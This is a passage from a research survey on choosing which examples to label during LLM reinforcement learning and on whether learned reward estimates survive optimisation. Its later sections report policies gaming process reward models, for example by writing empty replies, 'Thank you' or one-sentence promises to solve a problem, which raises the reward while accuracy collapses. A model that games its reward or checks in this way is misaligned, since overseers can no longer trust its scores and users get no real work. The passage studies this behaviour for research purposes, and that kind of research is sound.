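The only benefit of selection by uncertainty was stability. In six settings, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 9 to 12 points on average, and the spread between runs is about what you would expect if one run in three had collapsed. Selection by uncertainty had the higher win rate in all six and preserved accuracy in four. The clearest cases Oh and colleagues found were with Gemma-2B, a fragile model. In the other 21 settings, selection by uncertainty won only four times and never by more than two points, and in the last row of the table the pairs it selected led to a collapse.

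Selection also made each cycle of choosing, labelling and updating take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. That delay matters when a model supplies the labels. If a specialist supplied them, three extra minutes on one GPU would cost little compared with the specialist's time, and would be worthwhile if selection brought any benefit.

Oh and colleagues suggest that almost any sample of pairs will do, because responses from the current policy are already informative and modern models need only light steering. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and only one selection rule. Half of that rule selects pairs on which the model is confident, which isn't uncertainty sampling. The result is therefore strong evidence against this rule but weaker evidence against uncertainty sampling in general.

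### Unsure but right

Results on mathematics problems are similar. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on a tenth of the MATH training problems and averaged five runs. Random selection gave 31.0% accuracy. Choosing the problems with the highest perplexity, which is the reciprocal of the length-normalised score, gave 30.8%. Two rules for selecting different kinds of problem, and one that used a language model to choose the problems, gave between 30.4% and 31.1%. Training on the whole dataset gave only 33.2%, so there wasn't much room for any rule to improve on random selection.

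They trace the problem to correct answers that the model was unsure of. Unlikely tokens produce large updates, so reinforcing such an answer can produce an extreme gradient. A few such gradients make training unstable, and selecting uncertain problems makes them more common.

Yi and colleagues therefore look for problems on which the model is sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. They sample 64 responses to each problem and compute the point-biserial correlation between perplexity and correctness:

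r = (mean perplexity of right responses − mean perplexity of wrong ones) / s × √(share right × share wrong)

where s is the standard deviation of all the perplexities. Suppose two right responses have perplexities of 1.1 and 1.2, and two wrong ones have 1.5 and 1.8. Then r is −0.5 / 0.274 × 0.5 = −0.91. If the right and wrong responses changed places, r would be +0.91. The method keeps the problems with the most negative values.

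A second version works during training, choosing 30% of the problems in each batch. It averages each rollout's advantage divided by its perplexity, and gives negative advantages a different weight, γ. These are the MATH results in percent, always with 30% of the problems:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 73.2 | 63.8 | 52.0 |
| Chosen before training: random | 70.8 | 62.2 | 50.9 |
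| Chosen before training: perplexity | 71.0 | 61.6 | 49.8 |
| Chosen before training: correlation | 72.1 | 63.3 | 51.5 |
| Chosen in each batch: random | 68.2 | 58.8 | 50.6 |
| Chosen in each batch: perplexity | 72.1 | 62.5 | 51.6 |
| Chosen in each batch: advantage over perplexity | 72.9 | 64.0 | 52.5 |

The last row supports the claim that training on 30% of the data can match training on all of it. Yi and colleagues cite the cost of annotation as their motive, but their method reduces the number of training updates, not the number of labels. Both of their scores depend on which responses are right, so every problem needs an answer label before the method can discard 70% of them.

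It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from confidence. If every rollout had a perplexity of 1, the score used during training would reduce to (1 − γ)√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of rollouts that are right. With γ = 0.1, one of the better settings, the score would be 0.45 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.27 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero when all the rollouts are right or all are wrong. So even with a useless confidence signal, the score would still be a sensible filter for problems of medium difficulty. Yi and colleagues found that selecting the hardest 30% of problems did worse than random selection, but they did not test random selection among problems with both right and wrong rollouts.

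In the perplexity row, selection within batches beat random selection by 1.0 to 3.9 points on MATH and by 2.2 to 2.5 points on GSM8K. This result is more encouraging for anyone buying labels, because perplexity can be measured before the answer is known. One likely reason for the gain is that random selection fills part of each batch with problems the models already solve every time, of which there are many. Selection done before training can't adjust as the set of such problems changes.

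### What a label changes

*When Self-Belief Misleads* examines how much a label would change the training update. A few problems get checked answers, and the policy trains on majority votes for the rest. A checked answer changes the update only when the majority vote is wrong, and its value then depends on how far that vote would have misdirected training.

The corrective advantage gap measures this. It takes the GRPO advantages computed from the vote and from the true answer, and finds the distance between them:

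gap = √( Σ (advantage from true answer − advantage from vote)² )

Suppose six of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and two are right. Rewarding rollouts by majority vote gives each wrong one an advantage of +0.577 and each right one −1.732. Rewarding them by the true answer gives −0.577 and +1.732. The gap between the two sets of advantages is √(6 × 1.155² + 2 × 3.464²) = 5.66, the largest possible with eight rollouts, because the vote reverses the sign of every advantage.

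Now suppose that three rollouts agree on a wrong answer, two are right and three give other wrong answers. The vote still rewards the wrong group, but it also penalises three answers that deserve it, and the gap is 4.81. Here are these two cases and two others, with the entropy of the answers:

| Eight rollouts | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 5 different wrong answers | 1.67 | 0 |
| 3 agree on a wrong answer, 2 right, 3 other wrong answers | 1.49 | 4.81 |
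| 6 agree on a wrong answer, 2 right | 0.56 | 5.66 |
| 8 agree on a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling selects problems in the order of this table, starting at the top. Its first label would go to a problem where the vote was already right, and it would reach the most harmful vote third. *When Self-Belief Misleads* also relates the gap to the direction of the update. In the simplest case, with eight rollouts, the cosine of the angle between the voted update and the correct one is 1 − gap²/16. The cosine is −1 for the six-to-two split, so the voted update points exactly opposite to the correct one, and −0.45 for the more scattered answers.

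Ranking problems by the gap does more than avoid votes that were already right. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers limited every selection rule to problems with wrong votes. Ranking by the gap still gave the best results, while random and entropy-based selection still ended in collapse.

### CARE

Nobody can compute the gap without the true answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers:

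1. The policy writes eight rollouts for each problem in a batch. The classifiers receive the model's activations at the end of each one, its length, and the sizes of the groups of matching answers.
2. One classifier estimates the chance that the vote is right. The most reliable quarter of the problems (a tenth for the smallest model) train on their votes, with advantages scaled by that chance.
3. For the remaining problems, the other classifier predicts how many rollouts outside the majority are right. That number and the size of the majority determine the gap, so CARE can compute an expected value.
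4. The problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch, get checked answers. CARE drops the rest.
5. The new labels train the policy and both classifiers.

CARE's signal is therefore a trained estimate, fitted to answers bought along the way. The main experiment trained Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over six tests, in percent:

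| Problems that get checked answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the highest answer entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% with the lowest token probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20% with the largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

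In a 4-billion-parameter model, selecting by entropy did slightly worse than random selection, while CARE closed more than half of the gap between random selection and full labelling. Training with CARE took about 8% longer than with random selection, a far smaller overhead than Oh and colleagues measured.

CARE beat selection by the true gap, which should be impossible if all it did was choose which problems to label. It also discards doubtful votes, while every other rule in the table trains on all of them. The competing methods improved when they were trained without the voted problems, and CARE then beat most of them rather than all. Much of its lead therefore comes from discarding bad votes. Choosing which problems to label still contributes, since replacing the second classifier with random picks lowered accuracy.

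On logic puzzles where characters either always lie or always tell the truth, entropy scored 12.8% and random selection 29.6% with the 4-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy scored 29.8% and random selection 10.5%. This swing from a 17-point loss to a 19-point win probably reflects when each run went wrong more than which labels were useful, so comparisons among unstable runs can mislead. CARE scored 85.3% and 91.0% on the two models, close to the 90.2% and 92.7% from full labelling.

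The 20% budget applies to each batch, and training on mathematics made two passes through the data. If CARE chose different problems on each pass, up to 40% of the problems would have needed answers. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

### Choosing every label before training

*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) selects all its questions in advance, which suits a team that has to send experts a single batch. Its method, PivotTrace, counts the points, or pivots, where the model switches from one line of reasoning to another in a solution. A token counts as a pivot if tokens 20 to 100 positions later attend to it unusually strongly. Solutions with many pivots are more often wrong.

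A sample of 100 labelled problems then sets two cutoffs, where accuracy falls below 70% and below 30%. Problems with the most pivots get checked answers, those in the middle train on majority votes, and PivotTrace can drop those with the fewest. With Qwen3-4B-Base and about 14,000 problems, this meant labelling 29.3%. Other rules got the same number of labels. These are average accuracies on six mathematics tests, in percent:

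| Labels chosen by | All problems kept | 42% dropped as too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| Disagreement between answers | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| Token entropy | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Low self-certainty | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Pivot count | 48.9 | 49.5 |

Here even plain entropy beat random selection. It did about as well as random selection with twice as many labels, which gave 47.7%. Labelling every problem gave 49.2%.

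CARE measures entropy as the spread of final answers over eight rollouts, whereas this experiment measures the average spread of next-token probabilities in one response. This result may therefore not contradict CARE's table, even though both used the same base model and similar problems. The closest equivalent to CARE's measure in this experiment is disagreement between answers, which gained only 0.7 points over random selection when all problems stayed in training. CARE also tested entropy-based selection in runs that were collapsing.

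Token entropy can misrank problems by difficulty. When *Smart Picks in the Dark* sorted problems into fifths by token entropy, the highest fifth had a better success rate than the one below it. Sorting by pivot count kept the expected order, and the problems selected by pivot count mostly had success rates below 20%.

### Errors that selection never reaches

When all eight of a model's rollouts give the same wrong answer, the model looks perfectly certain. Its corrective advantage gap is also zero, because GRPO can't reinforce a right answer that no rollout contains. A label on that problem wouldn't help training, but it may be the most important label for anyone who needs to know whether the model can be trusted.

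Researchers call such mistakes unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently calls a white dog a cat, and argues that active learning can't discover errors like this because the model gives no sign of them. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) adds that a few errors among confident predictions are normal, so the aim is to find regions where errors are more common than the stated confidence implies.

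Errors are still much more common among low-confidence predictions. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that judge the sentiment of a text towards a named person or organisation. In one collection, 13.2% of all predictions were wrong, compared with 42.2% of the least confident tenth. Reviewing that tenth would therefore find 32% of the errors, about three times as many as reviewing a random tenth, but miss the other 68%. In a second collection, it would find 44%. More studies should report the share of a model's errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does.

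The remedy is to audit a random sample of the confident cases, large enough to rule out a high error rate. In the clinical-trial project described earlier, experts found no errors in 24 random checks of the more confident items, but the true error rate could still be nearly 12%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 checks with no errors.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure with a guarantee. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence is below a threshold and a random fraction of the others. The threshold rises when the expert finds an error in a random check, and falls slightly when the expert finds one below the threshold.

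Suppose the team wants at most 10% of the model's errors to escape review, spot-checks 5% of confident decisions, and uses a step size of 0.01. Each error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, and each error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. The threshold therefore settles when there are 170 errors below it for every one found by a spot check. Because only 5% of confident decisions are checked, each error found there represents about 20, of which 19 escape review. That makes 19 missed errors out of about 190 (170 plus 20), which is the intended 10%.

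The proof makes no assumptions about the confidence scores. If they are miscalibrated or even meaningless, the threshold rises and experts review more, but the guarantee still holds. However, the method needs errors to learn from. With these settings, the expected share of missed errors is within four percentage points of the target after 3,000 errors, so the bound is of little use for a system that rarely fails. The bound also depends on spot checks.

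### Measuring a model with selected labels

Random selection can also take uncertainty into account. In active testing, a team picks examples to label at random, but gives those the model is unsure about a higher chance of being picked. The team then corrects for the uneven sampling to estimate how well a fixed model performs, rather than using the labels to train it.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them doubtful and 900 confident. Half of the doubtful answers and 2% of the confident ones are wrong, so the true error rate is 6.8%. If a team labels 50 answers from each group, it can expect to find 25 errors among the doubtful answers and one among the confident ones. Dividing those 26 errors by the 100 labels would give an estimated error rate of 26%. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 answers gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%. The expected squared error of this weighted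 estimate is about 42% lower than with 100 labels drawn uniformly at random. If the team had labelled only doubtful answers, no weighting could have recovered the true rate.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a finer version in which every example has its own probability of selection. A second, often smaller model predicts where the tested model will do badly. On four text classification tasks, this lowered the typical estimation error by 32% compared with uniform sampling, which would need roughly 47% more labels to achieve the same reduction. A model with 7 billion parameters worked well as the predictor for one with 70 billion.

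The method failed in one case, on film reviews with a strong guide, because some reviews were wrongly labelled. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model did worst, 75% had an incorrect label, and the problem disappeared once Berrada and colleagues removed the examples with very high loss. Any rule that selects surprising examples, including one for choosing training data, is likely to select labelling mistakes too.

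### Why the results differ

Selection by uncertainty can help most where random labels are usually redundant. In *Smart Picks in the Dark*, more than 67% of randomly chosen labels went to questions the model already answered consistently and correctly. Labelling a wrong step is likewise more useful than confirming a right one, and ActPRM beat random selection on step labels. Selection can help less with preference labels, because two responses from the same policy tend to be alike and each label provides a little information about a general style, which a random sample covers well.

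The pool of candidates matters too. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got good results from selecting preference pairs, but they chose from the responses of 30 models of very different quality. An ensemble of small networks estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. Their two rules, which look for pairs with a large plausible difference in quality, matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. They also beat a rule that simply took the most uncertain pair. Which pairs are best to label depends on their purpose. Zhao and Jun favour near-ties because they want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, whereas Melikidze and colleagues want pairs that are good for training.

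The third difference is the type of estimator. Selecting by raw confidence sometimes did better than random selection and sometimes did worse, while estimators fitted to labels, as in CARE, ActPRM and ActiveUltraFeedback, gave more consistent gains. This pattern is only suggestive, because the methods' developers ran the comparisons themselves and each method includes more than a ranking by uncertainty.

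Random selection can be useful even as part of a selective method. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) selected from responses already marked correct or incorrect. Choosing the correct responses by a quality score and the incorrect ones at random gave 19.3% accuracy, against 17.5% for choosing both at random. Choosing both by quality did worse than random selection, apparently because the model then saw too few kinds of failure.

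### A comparison that would settle it

The existing comparisons are flawed mainly because the methods differ in more than which problems they label. A fair test would combine each way of choosing problems to label (at random, by highest raw uncertainty, or with a trained estimator) with each way of handling the unlabelled problems (training on all the votes, only the reliable ones, or none). Random selection would then have the same protection from bad votes as CARE, and the same filter for problems that the model always solves.

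Each combination should be run at several budgets, with training settings tuned for each budget. The most useful result would be the number of random labels needed to match a given number of selected ones. A team could then compare the cost of the extra random labels with the cost of computing the selection, and simply buy more labels when that is cheaper.

The differences between methods are often around one point, so repeated runs are essential. In the small MATH experiment by Yi and colleagues, results for selection by perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. With that spread, a one-point difference reaches two standard errors with three runs per method, but a half-point difference needs twelve. Results vary far more when training collapses. The test should include results for every final checkpoint and use human preference labels for at least one task, because the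 labels in both *Random Is Hard to Beat* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* came from model judges.

Until someone runs the comparison, a team buying labels could reserve a fixed share of its budget for examples drawn uniformly at random. Those labels would reveal errors the model makes with high confidence and give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. They would also show whether selection by uncertainty finds more mistakes than random selection on the team's own task.

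## Do trained estimates survive being optimised against?

A trained estimate starts with an advantage over raw confidence because it has been compared with checked outcomes. But those outcomes are for answers the policy wrote before it was trained on the estimate. That training makes the policy write more of whatever the estimator scores highly, including answers the estimator overrates.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a question. Half are hasty and have a 0.5 chance of being right. Almost all the rest are careful and have a 0.9 chance. One in a thousand is empty and never right. The estimator gives the first two kinds their true probabilities but gives the empty answers 1.0. The average estimate and the accuracy are then both about 0.70, and the ECE is only 0.001. A test on 500 answers would probably not include any empty ones.

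*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same formula as the sharpening theorem to show why such errors matter. With the estimate as the reward, each answer's probability changes in proportion to e^(estimate/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimisation:

| β | Hasty | Careful | Empty | Average estimate | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
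| Before training | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 97.7% | 0.5% | 0.89 | 89% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 77% | 23% | 0.92 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 1.00 | 2% |

Mild optimisation has the effect the developer wants, but strong optimisation ruins the policy while the estimate keeps rising. The estimator stays accurate on hasty and careful answers throughout, and all the damage comes from a score that occurred too rarely for anyone to have tested it.

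### The scaling studies

Researchers first measured this pattern in reward models trained on preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then optimised the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

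- Picking the best of n responses: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

The fall must have some cause beyond random noise, such as errors concentrated in unusual outputs like the empty answers above. If the estimate were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as that reward, half of any apparent gain would be real, however far optimisation went.

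Larger reward models and more labels both improved the result. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the useful divergence by only 2.3 nats, which justifies choosing among about ten times as many candidates.

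The dependence on M fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The tests involved selecting or reweighting sampled responses, not training a policy.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Process reward models give a policy more to exploit, because they score every step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, then used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that point on. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest remaining score instead, and give no credit to steps after the worst one. Here is an invented failed solution to x² = 5x:

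| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Restate the equation | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Divide by x, losing x = 0 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| State the answer | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The sum strongly rewards planning even though the solution fails. In the real runs, policies trained on sums learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

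With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3% at its best checkpoint without any checked answers, compared with 48.3% for checked answers alone. It also needed about 30% as many steps to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500. But at about step 270, after that checkpoint, the process reward rose sharply while the share of right answers fell sharply. Something similar happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

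Using the minimum step score removes the incentive to pad a solution with safe steps but creates one to leave steps out, because each extra step could lower the score and a reply that makes no claims can't contain a wrong one. The policies ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without seeing what comes next, so its scores don't reflect whether a solution follows. In another version, an unsuitable baseline penalised responses with many steps, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

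Adding known answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the five-point lead over checked answers alone comes from nine questions on AMC, so the stability is the more convincing result. But in one run with doubled process rewards, the policy learned to produce long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

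### Estimated and true success during training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems with GRPO, using only process reward models for the reward. The average score from one of these, a Skywork model that estimates the chance of success, rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the Qwen model's accuracy never exceeded 4%.

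Tiwari and colleagues then rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so 43% of the increase from training came from style. Accuracy improved so little that the remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

The other reward model, from Qwen, is designed to detect the first wrong step, and its minimum score served as the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

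This was a hard test because such a small model rarely solves AIME problems. Training therefore had few right answers to reinforce, and gaming was the easiest way for the model to improve its score. Cheng and colleagues started with more capable policies, which made real progress first.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It trained a process reward model to write out its verification before judging each step, a remedy Cheng and colleagues had suggested. A policy trained on this model's judgements averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 38% when the reward came from checking answers and 34.0% when it came from a version that judged steps directly. This shows that a learned reward can beat a checker over one training run, but not that it would survive a longer one.

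*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trained a process reward model without labels, using the probabilities a language model gives to "right" and "wrong" marks after each step. Policies gamed this model less often and less severely than they gamed one trained on human labels for the same solutions. Human labels on a fixed set of solutions therefore don't guarantee robustness.

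Longer runs can also expose problems that don't appear in short ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process rewards for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Four ways to keep an estimate accurate

Developers can freeze the estimator, have it read the original model's activations, refresh it with new labels, or train it together with the policy. These can be combined, and they address different problems:

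| Approach | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the estimator | A reward that changes during training | Errors on outputs unlike its training data |
| Read the original model's activations | A policy that hides errors by changing its own activations | Text that misleads the original model as well |
| Refresh with new labels | Errors on outputs that the policy has come to favour | Gaming between refreshes, and the labeller's own mistakes |
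| Train with the policy | An estimator that lags behind the policy | A constant need for checked outcomes |

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a policy on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, using rewards from a frozen process reward model that estimated the chance that each action would lead to success. After about 400 updates the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the estimated reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that they would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose too.

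A frozen critic can still be useful if the policy doesn't optimise it very hard. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, built a system that answers questions from supplied passages. Three sets of trainable weights, added to one frozen language model, rewrite the question, select passages and write the answer. The critic is a small network that reads the sizes of the model's attention-head outputs. Jia and colleagues trained it once, on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Its AUROC on held-out pairs was 0.76. The reward is

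overlap with the reference answer − 0.08 × estimated risk of hallucination

With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system. The reductions with two other models were 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

To test whether the critic's judgements mattered, Jia and colleagues shuffled its scores among the answers in each batch. The overlap score was 44.4% without the critic, 46.2% with shuffled scores and 47.9% with the real ones, so about half of the gain didn't depend on knowing which answers were risky. The real scores mattered more for recall, which was 43.8% without the critic, 38.2% with shuffled scores and 48.1% with the real ones. These comparisons measure answer quality, not the hallucination rate.

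Exploiting the critic's errors could raise the system's reward only slightly. Lowering the estimated risk from 1 to 0 would add 0.08, as much as an eight-point gain in overlap. Reinforcement learning also lasted for only one pass through the data. Jia and colleagues did not measure the critic's accuracy again on the trained system's answers, and they leave updating the critic to future work.

In one of their examples, the passages didn't give a woman's cause of death, and the system answered "not mentioned". The critic rated this answer as high risk, although it was faithful to the passages. A policy optimised more strongly against this critic might learn to guess instead.

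### Do small probes leave less room for gaming?

Prasad and colleagues compute feature rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. They argue that a large reward model can fit the same labels in many ways, some of which fail on new outputs, while a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. Their results are consistent with this. The share of claims that the policy successfully corrected, as graded by Gemini, was still rising when training ended after 360 updates. The probes also selected good repairs equally well whether run on the trained policy's activations or the original model's.

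Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models were easier to over-optimise, which seems to suggest the opposite, but the comparison isn't straightforward. They varied the size of the whole network, while a probe is a small component that relies on the features of a 12-billion-parameter model. A policy can exploit errors in those features as well as errors in the probe.

Other parts of the design may also explain why gaming didn't appear. The reward requires each reply to be legible and on topic, which rules out the empty replies that defeated process reward models. Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimisation could produce gaming. Isolating the effect of size would require replacing the probe with a large reward model fitted to the same labels and leaving everything else unchanged.

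### New labels and joint training

Choudhury's main method updates the estimator, a process reward model, in every round. The current policy plays 10,000 games, and the estimator trains on the game's own record of which ones succeeded. The policy then optimises the new estimates while staying close to its previous version. Success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds, but progress still levelled off within each round as the policy began to exploit the estimator.

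A game that reports success provides new labels automatically, but in other settings people have to supply them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated the second case, with a larger reward model supplying preference labels in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank over four rounds but did not disappear, and most of the methods compared gained little after the third. Training on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so these details may not carry over to larger models.

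CARE refreshes its classifiers in a similar way, but doesn't use them as the reward.

Joint training goes further and updates the estimator throughout. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, in which a process reward model scores each token of the current rollouts and learns from whether their final answers are right. RLCR does something similar for stated confidence, since a checker grades every rollout. This keeps the estimates based on what the policy currently writes. However, it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, and a correct final answer still doesn't show which steps were valid. Any benefit has to come from better credit for individual steps, and it may be small. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, barely more than the 48.3% from their own run with checked answers alone.

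### Fresh labels throughout training

To test whether an estimate survives optimisation, researchers need to label the policy's outputs throughout training. Every 25 updates, they could label 400 outputs chosen at random and another 100 from the highest-scoring 1%. The random sample measures the gap between average estimate and accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.023 when 70% of outputs are right. The high-scoring sample reveals problems earlier. In the example at the start of this section, empty answers make up 0.5% of outputs at β = 0.1. The random sample would include about two of them, and the high-scoring sample about 50.

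Over 500 updates this takes 10,000 labels per run. They should come from a different source than the estimator's training labels, because otherwise an estimator that had learned the source's mistakes would look accurate. Neither the policy nor the estimator should train on them. Mathematics is the natural place to start, since a program can check the final answers.

The experiment should run all four approaches from the same starting policy, with both a small probe and a large reward model. The frozen estimator should get as many training labels in total as the refreshed one, so that any difference between them reflects when the labels arrived rather than how many there were. As in the test for collapse, researchers should plot the results against KL divergence and continue optimising well past the point where the frozen estimator fails. The result to plot here is the gap between the estimate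 and accuracy. If that gap stays near zero for one approach while accuracy keeps rising, the estimate has survived optimisation under that approach.
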